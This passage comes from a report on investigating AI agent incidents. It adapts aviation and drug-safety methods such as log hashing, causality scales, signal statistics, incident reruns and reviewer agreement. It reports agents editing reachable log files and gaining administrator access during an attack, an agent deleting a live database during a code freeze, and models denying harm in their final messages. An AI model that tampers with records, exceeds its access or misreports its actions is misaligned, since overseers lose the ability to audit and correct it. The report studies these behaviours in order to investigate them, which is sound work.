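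The agent should also have no way to change its own official record. During the Hugging Face attack, agents often edited log files that they could reach. Wijk and colleagues found that this did not affect the transcripts they read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. They were less sure about the copy of the agents' message board, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

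Cryptographic hashes can make such changes detectable without giving anyone else the records. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. The vendor could send the network a hash of each day's session records. In a later dispute, the network would recompute the hash from the file the vendor produced and compare it with the earlier one. If OpenAI had submitted daily hashes of the message board, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages before 20 July.

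*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how this could work for a team of agents that fixes faulty computer settings. The system would register hashes at six points, including when a person approves a change and when an agent carries it out. If an auditor later doubted that the change was approved before it was carried out, the investigator could check the stored files against the registered hashes. The scheme is a proposal illustrated with an invented scenario, and it protects only what the system captured before anyone tampered with it. A false entry would still get a valid hash. Hashing also cannot replace retention, because a record the vendor has deleted cannot be recovered from its hash.

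*NovaFabric* (2026) sets a higher standard for what it calls audit-grade evidence. Without relying on a particular vendor's software, an outsider should be able to detect later changes and replay the agent's run under controlled conditions. The holder should be able to remove secrets before sharing the file and include a signed statement that it has done so. This would be especially useful to a network, because a vendor could hide other customers' names without leaving the investigator to wonder what else it had removed.

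Responsibility for all this falls on several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures an agent's inputs, actions, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The company that deploys the agent should protect the logs from tampering. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the logs consistent. In the deleted-records case, the vendor would probably be responsible for most of these tasks, even though it is a party to the dispute.

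### Estimating how much is missing

A file can be unaltered and still incomplete. To check that a file is complete, an investigator needs a second list of the same events from another source. The firm's database log lists every command the database received, and the vendor's session record should contain every command the agent sent. The investigator can take a random sample of the commands that the firm's log attributes to the agent and look for each one in the vendor's record.

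If a share *m* of the commands is missing from the vendor's record, the chance that a random sample of *n* commands includes none of the missing ones is:

(1 − *m*)^*n*

Suppose the investigator samples 100 commands and finds them all. If 3% of all commands were missing, the chance of this result would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The investigator can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 3% are missing. Finding all of 300 sampled commands would lower that limit to about 1%. If the investigator sampled 100 and could not find one of them, the limit would rise to about 5%.

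This method detects general gaps well but could easily miss one careful deletion. If the agent sent 20,000 commands and the vendor removed only the one that mattered, a sample of 100 commands would have a 0.5% chance of including it. The investigator should read every entry from the hours around the loss and use sampling for the rest.

Small samples also leave wide margins of error. During their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had 15 randomly selected messages that concerned the attack, and could trace only three to their authors in the transcripts they held. From that result alone, the true share of messages whose authors were in the transcripts could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. When OpenAI searched more carefully, it traced six of the 15. Its estimate of about 30% came from a larger test, in which it traced 25% of about 300 messages and allowed for some that its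 search had missed. A sample of that size narrows the margin to about five percentage points either way. A failed search does not prove that a record is missing, so someone should recheck the failures before accusing a company of withholding records.

Failed matches can also show why records are missing. When Wijk and colleagues repeated the test on the fuller set of transcripts, most of the messages they could not match to an exact action came from agents whose transcripts had broken off early or lost some activity in a technical reset. Both explanations are more innocent than deliberate removal, and OpenAI could fix both problems in future logging.

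### Comparing the two sides' logs

The victim's own logs are often the best check on a developer's account, because the developer did not create them. Hugging Face's records, for example, helped to identify OpenAI's agents. Hoefer describes another case where this check is possible. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Anthropic reported this itself. The department, which said it had processed none of the applications, could verify that number by counting the entries in its own system.

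Comparing logs also requires accurate times. The transcripts from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each agent but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were good enough for a timeline covering several days, but in the deleted-records case, the order of two events a few seconds apart could decide who was right. If the vendor's clock ran 40 seconds slow, an instruction typed after the deletion could appear to have come before it. An investigator can correct for this by finding an event that appears in both logs, such as the agent connecting to the database, and measuring the difference between its two recorded times.

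### Encouraging people to be candid

Logs rarely show that an engineer warned a manager about the agent's permissions. An investigator has to learn this from people who may fear losing their jobs or helping someone sue their employer. Aviation has several protections for such people, each covering something different.

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 bars parties from using any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, so an airline can help the NTSB find the cause without worrying that a jury will hear the report. The NTSB's regulations distinguish this report, which states the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. Investigators can also testify about facts they established, but they cannot give opinions.

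Cockpit recordings have separate protection, because pilots might speak less freely if they expected the recordings to become public. Under *49 USC 1114*, the NTSB may not release the recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Someone suing over a crash can obtain the recording only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case and keep it under seal.

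An AI agent has no privacy to protect, but its session record may contain a user's medical questions or a company's source code. The rules for cockpit recordings would suit this material well. A network could publish the passages that support its findings and let a judge decide whether a litigant needs the rest.

Confidential reporting covers people who come forward before an accident. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which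 has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports before adding them to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA also offers people who report a safe harbour from specified penalties. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to NASA within ten days will generally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. Crimes, accidents and deliberate breaches do not qualify.

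An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could collect near misses that no law requires companies to report. Reports should go to a body that neither regulates nor employs the people who write them, and a verification network could be that body. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft but perhaps only a few dozen know how a particular unreleased model behaved last week. Removing an engineer's name from a report would not hide the source from colleagues, so the network might have to delay publication or combine several reports.

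Safe harbours for companies would need strict conditions. A regulator could waive the fine for an accidental late report if the company reported within days of discovering the incident and preserved all the records. A company that hid the incident or deleted its logs should lose the protection. Only a government can make these promises binding. A private network can promise confidentiality, but a court might still order it to hand over its interview notes. The network should tell people about this risk before they speak.

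### Whether protection shields the culpable

Critics can object that these rules protect the people who most deserve to face consequences. If an airline skipped an inspection and a crash followed, the victims' families cannot show a jury the most authoritative finding that the two were connected. Under the same rule, an AI vendor that ignored repeated warnings could cooperate with a network, receive a damning report, and keep it out of court.

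Supporters can reply that the rules leave the underlying facts available. The families can demand the airline's maintenance records, question its mechanics under oath and hire their own experts. They can also use the NTSB's factual reports, but they have to prove their case without its official conclusion. The airline cannot make a document secret by giving it to the NTSB.

This reply is convincing for air crashes, where claims are large enough to pay for lawyers and experts. It is weaker for small AI incidents. If the firm in the deleted-records case lost €40,000 of business, it might spend much of that on an expert to interpret the session record. Excluding the network's report could then effectively end the lawsuit. The reply also depends on the facts surviving until a court asks for them, which is doubtful when vendors delete logs after a month.

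An AI rule should therefore be narrower than the aviation one. It could keep interview statements, confidential sources' identities and the network's opinion on cause out of damages suits, while letting courts use the network's factual findings and the original logs. Some vendors would share less with the network as a result. But a court could already order them to produce the logs, so they would give up little by sharing them earlier.

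## Working out what caused the harm

An investigator who has every log still has to judge what caused the harm. If an employee in the deleted-records case gave the agent a vague instruction, the firm could blame the agent for misreading it, and the vendor could blame the employee for writing it. Medicine has well-developed methods for this kind of judgement, because people who fall ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway.

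### Grading a single case

Suppose blood tests reveal liver damage in a patient who started a new antibiotic three weeks ago. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) lists four criteria for judging such a case under the World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system: the timing, other possible causes, whether the patient recovers after stopping the drug, and whether the reaction returns after restarting it.

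The system has six categories, four of which grade how likely it is that the drug caused the event. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) sets out their criteria.

| Category | Timing | Other causes | After stopping the drug | After restarting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Event returns, if a test is necessary |
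| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response | No test required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing | No test required |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausibly explain it | No criterion | No criterion |

A case should meet every criterion in its row reasonably well, and "certain" also requires a specific, recognised medical event. Assessors use "conditional" while they wait for more data, and "unassessable" when the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it. The guidance deliberately leaves much to the assessor's judgement, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*.

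The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, replaces some of that judgement with ten questions and a fixed number of points for each answer. The table lists the points as given in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage caused by drugs, and shows the scores for the antibiotic case. "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Antibiotic case |
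|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 (the label lists it) |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping it or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (nobody tried) |
| 5. Could another cause explain the reaction by itself? | −1 | +2 | +2 (tests excluded other causes) |
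| 6. Did the reaction return after a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (nobody tried) |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 (nobody measured it) |
| 8. Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 (the dose stayed the same) |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 (blood tests) |
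| Total | | | 7 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The antibiotic case is therefore "probable". If the tests had found viral hepatitis, question 5 would score −1 and the total would fall to 4, making the case "possible".

The case could score 9 if the patient took the antibiotic again and fell ill again, but few doctors would risk that. The scoring rules also allow a "yes" to question 4 when the link between the drug and the reaction is well known and a repeat test would be unethical. The case could therefore be rated definite without any new evidence about this patient.

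According to LiverTox, the scale is of limited use for liver damage, partly because it gives no weight to how soon the damage appeared. RUCAM, a scale that specialists often use for the liver, gives an extra point if the damage began between 5 and 90 days after the first dose. A general scale for AI incidents would probably have the same weakness, since a deleted database and a biased hiring decision leave different evidence. A 2008 review counted 34 methods for working out the cause of harm in medicine, and Manjhi and colleagues found that none had become the accepted standard.

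### Looking for patterns across many reports

Assessors cannot grade millions of reports one by one, so software first looks for combinations of drug and event that appear together unusually often. It starts with the number of reports that would mention both if the two were unrelated:

*E* = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the event) ÷ all reports

It then compares this expected count, *E*, with the observed count, *O*. One common measure is the information component:

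IC = log₂[(*O* + 0.5) ÷ (*E* + 0.5)]

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name a drug and 5,000 describe liver failure. The expected count is 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10. If 30 reports mention both, the IC is log₂(30.5 ÷ 10.5), or about 1.54. An IC of 0 means the observed count matches the expected one, and each additional point means roughly twice as many reports.

Adding 0.5 to both counts prevents a handful of reports from producing a huge score. A single report when *E* is 0.01 is 100 times the expected number, but its IC is only about 1.6. Analysts also calculate a lower 95% limit, using a formula in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs:

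lower limit = IC − 3.3(*O* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(*O* + 0.5)^(−3/2)

The lower limit for the 30 reports is about 0.93, which is above 0, so the combination deserves a closer look. For the single report, the lower limit is about −2.2, so analysts would normally wait for more reports.

A high IC can still be misleading. If a lawsuit had prompted 20 of the 30 reports, removing them would leave only 10, about as many as expected, and the signal would disappear. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium* examined 21 years of reports to the FDA about one drug and found that lawyers had submitted 49.2% of them. The FDA warns that publicity affects what people report, and that people can submit a report without proving a causal link.

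Like a raw count of reports, the IC doesn't measure how common a harm is. It could be the same whether thirty cases occurred among 3,000 users (1 in 100) or 3 million (1 in 100,000). Drug regulators can rarely tell from the reports alone how many people took the drug.

*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm about statins, which lower cholesterol. Reports of the nerve disease ALS were unusually common among statin users, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. Hammad and colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer false alarms, but the later studies support their example. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page recommends assessing such groups of reports with the Bradford Hill criteria, which include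 the strength and consistency of an association and whether it has a plausible mechanism.

An AI equivalent would have far fewer reports than the 44 million in VigiBase. Suppose 20 of the AI Incident Database's 1,597 incidents involved the same agent and 40 involved deleted data. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 0.5 incidents to involve both. Three such incidents would be six times as many as expected, but the lower limit of the IC would still be about −0.3.

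Agents also change so often that older reports may concern a different product, and AI incident databases use different categories. Sidhu and colleagues describe how to count a recurring failure, as one incident or many, as an open problem, and the observed count depends on that choice. No one routinely measures how often employees delete the wrong records, which would be the natural comparison for an agent's error rate.

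Vendors can count how many sessions their agents run, so AI investigators could divide confirmed incidents by sessions to get an incident rate, which drug-safety databases cannot provide. This rate would still miss harm that nobody noticed or reported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

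### Rebuilding incidents to test the cause

Restarting a drug to test whether it caused harm may injure the patient, but an investigator can safely rerun an AI agent on a copy of a database. ROGUE-AI, a November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, rebuilt reported incidents offline, with and without the suspected cause, and ran AI models on both versions.

AI agents did most of the work. In six rounds of web searches, they collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 records as they stood and another 76 (three in ten) after corrections, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records, including the Swedish television story, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.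 The corrections suggest that press reports can be unreliable on details. The checks could not catch errors in the companies' own accounts.

Two models from different vendors then labelled each incident with where the agent was working, whether an attacker was involved, what the root cause was and other details. They disagreed on at least one label for 134 incidents, and a third model settled most of these. One of the researchers checked the attacker and root-cause labels for 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with all of them. That is encouraging, but a sample this small could contain no errors even if the true error rate were almost 10%.

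The researchers kept 199 incidents that they had verified and could reproduce without training a model, and in which the agent's own choice caused the harm. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use rather than in tests, demonstrations or attack campaigns. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker, and in most of those, an agent doing its assigned task overlooked an ordinary hazard.

One of the 62 happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. According to the report, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a faulty search, and running the project's normal tests wipes 1,206 records from the live database. In the control version, the same tests use a temporary database. The effect of the suspected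 cause is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm with the hazard present) − P(harm with the hazard removed)

A program inspected the files and databases after each run to decide whether harm had occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents for $3.28 each. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times on each version. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard caused harm, compared with at most 1% of runs without it.

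They also concluded that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications, but this figure includes successes from follow-up tests. In the main tests, the five models caused harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). In 32 of the 108 (30%), the difference from the control was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Older or weaker models then reproduced the harm in another 23, and 16 more replications succeeded after changes such as giving the agent more time or restoring a product detail. The remaining 12 never succeeded.

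People who keep adjusting a test until it works will reproduce more incidents, so 53% is the better guide to what current models do on a first attempt. The extra attempts were still useful because the control versions received the same changes, and because some failures were due to details the original reports had left out.

Rebuilding an incident also introduces uncertainty. A second AI builder reconstructed 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The two sets caused harm at similar overall rates, but their results matched on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. With about three runs each, chance could explain some of the disagreement. In a disputed case, a network should still have two members build separate replications before it relies on either.

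Wang and colleagues also tested part of the Hugging Face attack. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate workspaces and made the task impossible for half of them by withholding a decryption key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents used it to ask for their key. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted anything, although the board was still running. This supports the outside investigators' finding that impossible tasks and a shared board contributed to the attack, and shows that a model from another company can take the attack's first step. The study could not recreate the escape or the break-in that followed.

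### What a rerun can and cannot show

A successful replication shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm in the models tested, but not that it did so in the actual incident, since a different mistake could have led to the same deletion. An investigator needs the original logs to determine which mistake caused the deletion.

A failed replication is even weaker evidence. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was real, but it was among the 12 incidents that no model reproduced. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the hidden instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. Seven of the other failed replications involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports on those incidents described little of what the agent had seen beforehand.

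Models also behave differently from one run to the next. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3, rounded up). Three runs would give only about a 6% chance, and 30 runs about 45%. A 2% failure rate is serious in practice, because an agent that maintained 10,000 databases every night would damage about 200 of them.

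Seeing the behaviour once does not establish its cause. If the control version never caused harm, an investigator would need at least five harmful runs with the hazard before a standard test would find the difference significant at the 5% level. If the hazard led to harm in 2% of runs, it would take about 460 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of seeing five. This is affordable for short tasks, since a run on the most expensive model in the main tests cost about four cents, and all 920 runs would cost less than $40. Long sessions would cost much more, and someone must first build a faithful copy of the original system.

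The choice of model can reverse the result of a replication. In the Replit replication, about half of the five models' runs with the shared database wiped the live records, but one model, GPT-5.6-luna, did so in none of its 66 runs. An investigator who tested only that model might have wrongly doubted the report.

Updates create the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Wang and colleagues tested later, caused no harm in five replications in which at least four of the earlier models had caused harm. A vendor could truthfully say that its current agent does not delete the records, even if the version running on the day of the loss regularly did. The network should therefore rerun the original version where it can get access. If it has to use a newer one, it should say so beside the result.

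### When several causes combine

Wang and colleagues also examined 208 runs that ended in harm. They stopped each run just before its first harmful step, changed one thing, such as adding a warning or removing pressure from the task, and had the same model choose that step again five times. In 118 of the runs, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. In 62 of those, two or more changes did so, so choosing a single cause would have been partly arbitrary.

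Accident investigation boards often face this problem, and international aviation rules let them report several kinds of conclusion. Findings are facts and judgements the investigators established, including some that did not cause the accident. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors are those that made it more likely or more severe.

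US law requires the NTSB to determine the cause or probable cause of the accidents it investigates. The Alaska Airlines panel blew out in 2024 because the bolts securing it were missing. In its 2025 finding of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the blowout to Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee factory staff who removed and refitted parts. It listed weak federal oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor.

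Some boards avoid naming a single cause. Australia's transport safety board usually lists contributing factors, followed by other factors that increased risk. The argument for this is that readers tend to treat "the cause" as the party to blame and pay less attention to everything else that could be fixed. Which factor seems most important also depends on the reader, since an airline can change its training but cannot redesign the aircraft.

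The argument for naming a probable cause is that it forces investigators to decide what mattered most. A list of twelve factors can hide that one mattered far more than the others. An AI incident network could reduce this problem by listing every contributing factor with the evidence for each, including how much the harm fell in reruns without that factor.

### Grading the deleted-records case

The table adapts the Naranjo scale to the firm's claim that the agent deleted the records through its own error. This version is an unvalidated illustration, and its points and cut-offs come from the original scale, which was made for drugs. The firm's database logs show that the agent ran the command, and the firm's settings show that the agent could delete far more than its task required. The vendor has not yet released the session record.

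| Adapted question | Yes / no | Session record missing | Record shows no request to delete | Record shows a clear request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have investigators confirmed this error in this agent before? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the loss follow the agent's command? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did repeated deletions stop when the firm switched the agent off? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
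| 4. Did the agent delete the records again in a rerun? | +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else, such as an employee's request, explain the deletion? | −1 / +2 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| 6. Did the agent also delete the records in reruns without the suspected trigger? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did the agent have more access than it needed? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 8. Did changing its access change the damage in tests? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
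| 9. Had the agent made a similar error at this firm? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Do records confirm the loss? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 4 (possible) | 6 (probable) | 3 (possible) |

The most important missing log is the session record. If it is complete and nobody asked for the deletion, the grade rises from possible to probable. Investigators could also rerun the session faithfully, because they would know exactly what the agent had read. If the agent deleted the records again in the rerun, but not after investigators removed the suspected trigger, the total would reach 9, which is graded definite.

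The last column shows a fault in the scale. If an employee clearly asked the agent to delete everything, the agent made no error, yet the scale still grades an agent error as "possible". A rerun would make this worse, because an obedient agent would delete the records again, adding 2 points and raising the grade to "probable".

The WHO-UMC system handles this better, because a case cannot be rated "probable" while another explanation is just as likely. An AI scale should borrow that rule and let question 5 limit the grade. A clear request would make the firm's claim "doubtful" whatever the other answers were. No case could be rated above "possible" until someone had checked for a request.

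While the vendor withholds the session record, the network could grade the case as conditional and name the record it needs. If the vendor has deleted the record and no copy survives, the case might remain unassessable.

The record might instead contain the vague instruction "clear out the old customers". Investigators could then run the agent 150 times with those words and 150 times with a precise list of the customers to delete. If it erased the whole database in 40 of the first 150 runs and none of the second, the vague wording would be a contributing factor. So would the agent's failure to ask for confirmation before deleting everything, and the access that allowed the deletion. If the firm's old backup also turned out to be unusable, that would have contributed to the firm's losses but not to the deletion.

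## Settling disagreement between experts

Two reviewers could read the same session record in the deleted-records case and disagree about whether the employee's vague instruction or the agent's reading of it mattered more. A network needs to know how often its reviewers disagree and have a fair way to reach a finding when they do.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two assessors give the same answer. It can mislead, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if neither has read the files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

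κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share we would expect if each assessor kept the same total of each answer but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

Suppose two assessors each read 100 incident reports and decide whether an AI agent caused the harm.

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
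|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First assessor: no | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 92 reports. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and "no" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.8872.

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

Although the assessors agreed on 92% of the reports, they disagreed on most of the ones that matter. At least one assessor blamed the agent in ten reports, but both did in only two. If they had instead agreed on 46 "yes" and 46 "no" answers, with the same eight disagreements, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

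Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors' skill, so a network should publish the full table beside it. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only a convention.

### How often experts disagree

Drug-safety experts can disagree widely when each relies on personal judgement. Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, gave five senior experts 31 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction. Each expert estimated the probability that the drug was responsible, and the researchers sorted the estimates into seven levels, from "ruled out" to "certain". The experts' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.05).

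Using seven levels makes agreement hard, since estimates of 25% and 26% fall into different levels. But the experts also disagreed about most of the seven criteria behind their estimates. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 for a criterion about physical evidence, such as a toxic level of the drug in the blood, and no higher than 0.38 for any other. Experts apparently agree more easily on whether a test result exists than on what a patient's history means.

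Written criteria can help, but a more rigid method doesn't always produce more agreement. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, four experienced raters judged 48 cases from South African hospitals, with two raters applying each method to each case. The pairs agreed on 34 cases (kappa 0.61) when they used the WHO-UMC categories, which leave much to judgement, but on only 22 (kappa 0.27) when they used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The flowchart's developers had reported high agreement when they used it themselves.

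Much of the disagreement came from a question about how likely the patient's underlying disease was to explain the event. The two clinicians answered "low" 17 times out of 27, while the two pharmacists did so 7 times out of 28. The flowchart had narrowed a disagreement about the whole case to one question, which is still useful because a network that records the answer to each question can find the one that needs rewriting.

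Practice also seems to help experts agree. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, a 2026 study, three experts tried the WHO-UMC system on five practice cases and missed their target kappa of at least 0.50. After discussing how to read the criteria, they reached 0.64 on five new cases, then 0.76 on the 337 judgements in the main study. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* followed nearly the same steps and reached 0.75. The later cases may have been easier, and discussing the criteria may have led the experts to make the same mistakes. Even so, a few practice cases take little time, and an AI network should require them before reviewers judge real incidents.

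Studies of fact-checkers seem to contradict each other. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had ratings from both. They gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared claims (64%), with a kappa of 0.47, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site. In a 2017 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim put kappa at 0.52, which he still considered much too low for social science. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on claims in the "Half True" to "Mostly False" range.

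Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about PolitiFact and Snopes. They used software to find 749 Snopes articles that matched a PolitiFact claim. The two organisations gave identical ratings in 521 cases (70%). The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
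|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, but PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that only one case was a true conflict between Snopes and PolitiFact. That count is too low, because a difference in focus can be a real disagreement about what a claim means. Both organisations knew that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim that they had "False", but PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. An AI vendor would care a great deal which of those ratings was given to a claim about its product.

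The two studies found similar raw agreement rates, 64% and 70%. Their conclusions differ mostly because Lim counted every difference in ratings, while Lee and colleagues concluded that most were not real disagreements. The samples also differed, since Lim studied statements by presidential candidates, who often speak ambiguously, while Snopes also checks many internet rumours that are plainly true or false.

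An AI incident network could prevent many of these disagreements by giving its reviewers the same categories and agreeing on the exact claim beforehand. It should also date each verdict. Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before a heart attack. PolitiFact rated it false three days later, and both verdicts may have been right when published.

### Two reviewers, then a third

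Clinical trials have a standard way to handle disagreement about individual events. Suppose a patient in a trial of a heart drug goes to hospital with chest pain. The local doctor sends the scans and blood tests to an event adjudication committee, and staff remove anything that reveals which treatment the patient received. Two reviewers separately decide whether the patient had a heart attack under the trial's definition. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a third reviewer breaks the tie or the whole committee discusses the case.

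Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, worked out how much the extra reviewers help. Suppose each reviewer wrongly reports a heart attack in 10% of the patients who did not have one, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three will be wrong with probability:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so most cases need only two. Kahan and colleagues found little benefit in using more than three reviewers.

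But if all three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. This could easily happen in an AI incident network. Reviewers who worked at the same laboratory may share its assumptions, and reviewers who use the same AI model to summarise long transcripts may all miss what the model left out. The outside team at OpenAI relied on one model for most of its reading. A network should give its two reviewers different models, or have one of them read the key passages without a model.

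Sending only suspected events to the committee saves money but causes the trial to miss more real events. If the local doctor misses 10% of heart attacks and a central reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest, the trial misses 19% in total, because nobody rechecks the cases the doctor dismissed. An AI incident network that reviewed only the incidents its first reader blamed on an agent would miss real cases in the same way.

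*The effect of SENATOR*, the protocol for a trial of prescribing software for older patients, describes a better compromise, in which every case gets some outside review and harder cases get more. If the local investigator considers a drug reaction "certain" or "unlikely" and a second official agrees, one blinded reviewer from another hospital checks the case. If the investigator is less sure, two reviewers judge it separately. If they disagree, more reviewers join, to a maximum of five.

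### Whether adjudication changes results

*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* presents central adjudication by trial committees as a routine practice with little evidence behind it. The largest test is a 2016 Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues combined 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which local assessors and a committee had both judged the same subjective outcome.

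For each trial, they divided the treatment's odds ratio based on the local assessors' judgments by the odds ratio based on the committee's. A ratio below 1 means that the local assessors made the new treatment look better. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so committees made no difference overall to the estimated treatment effect.

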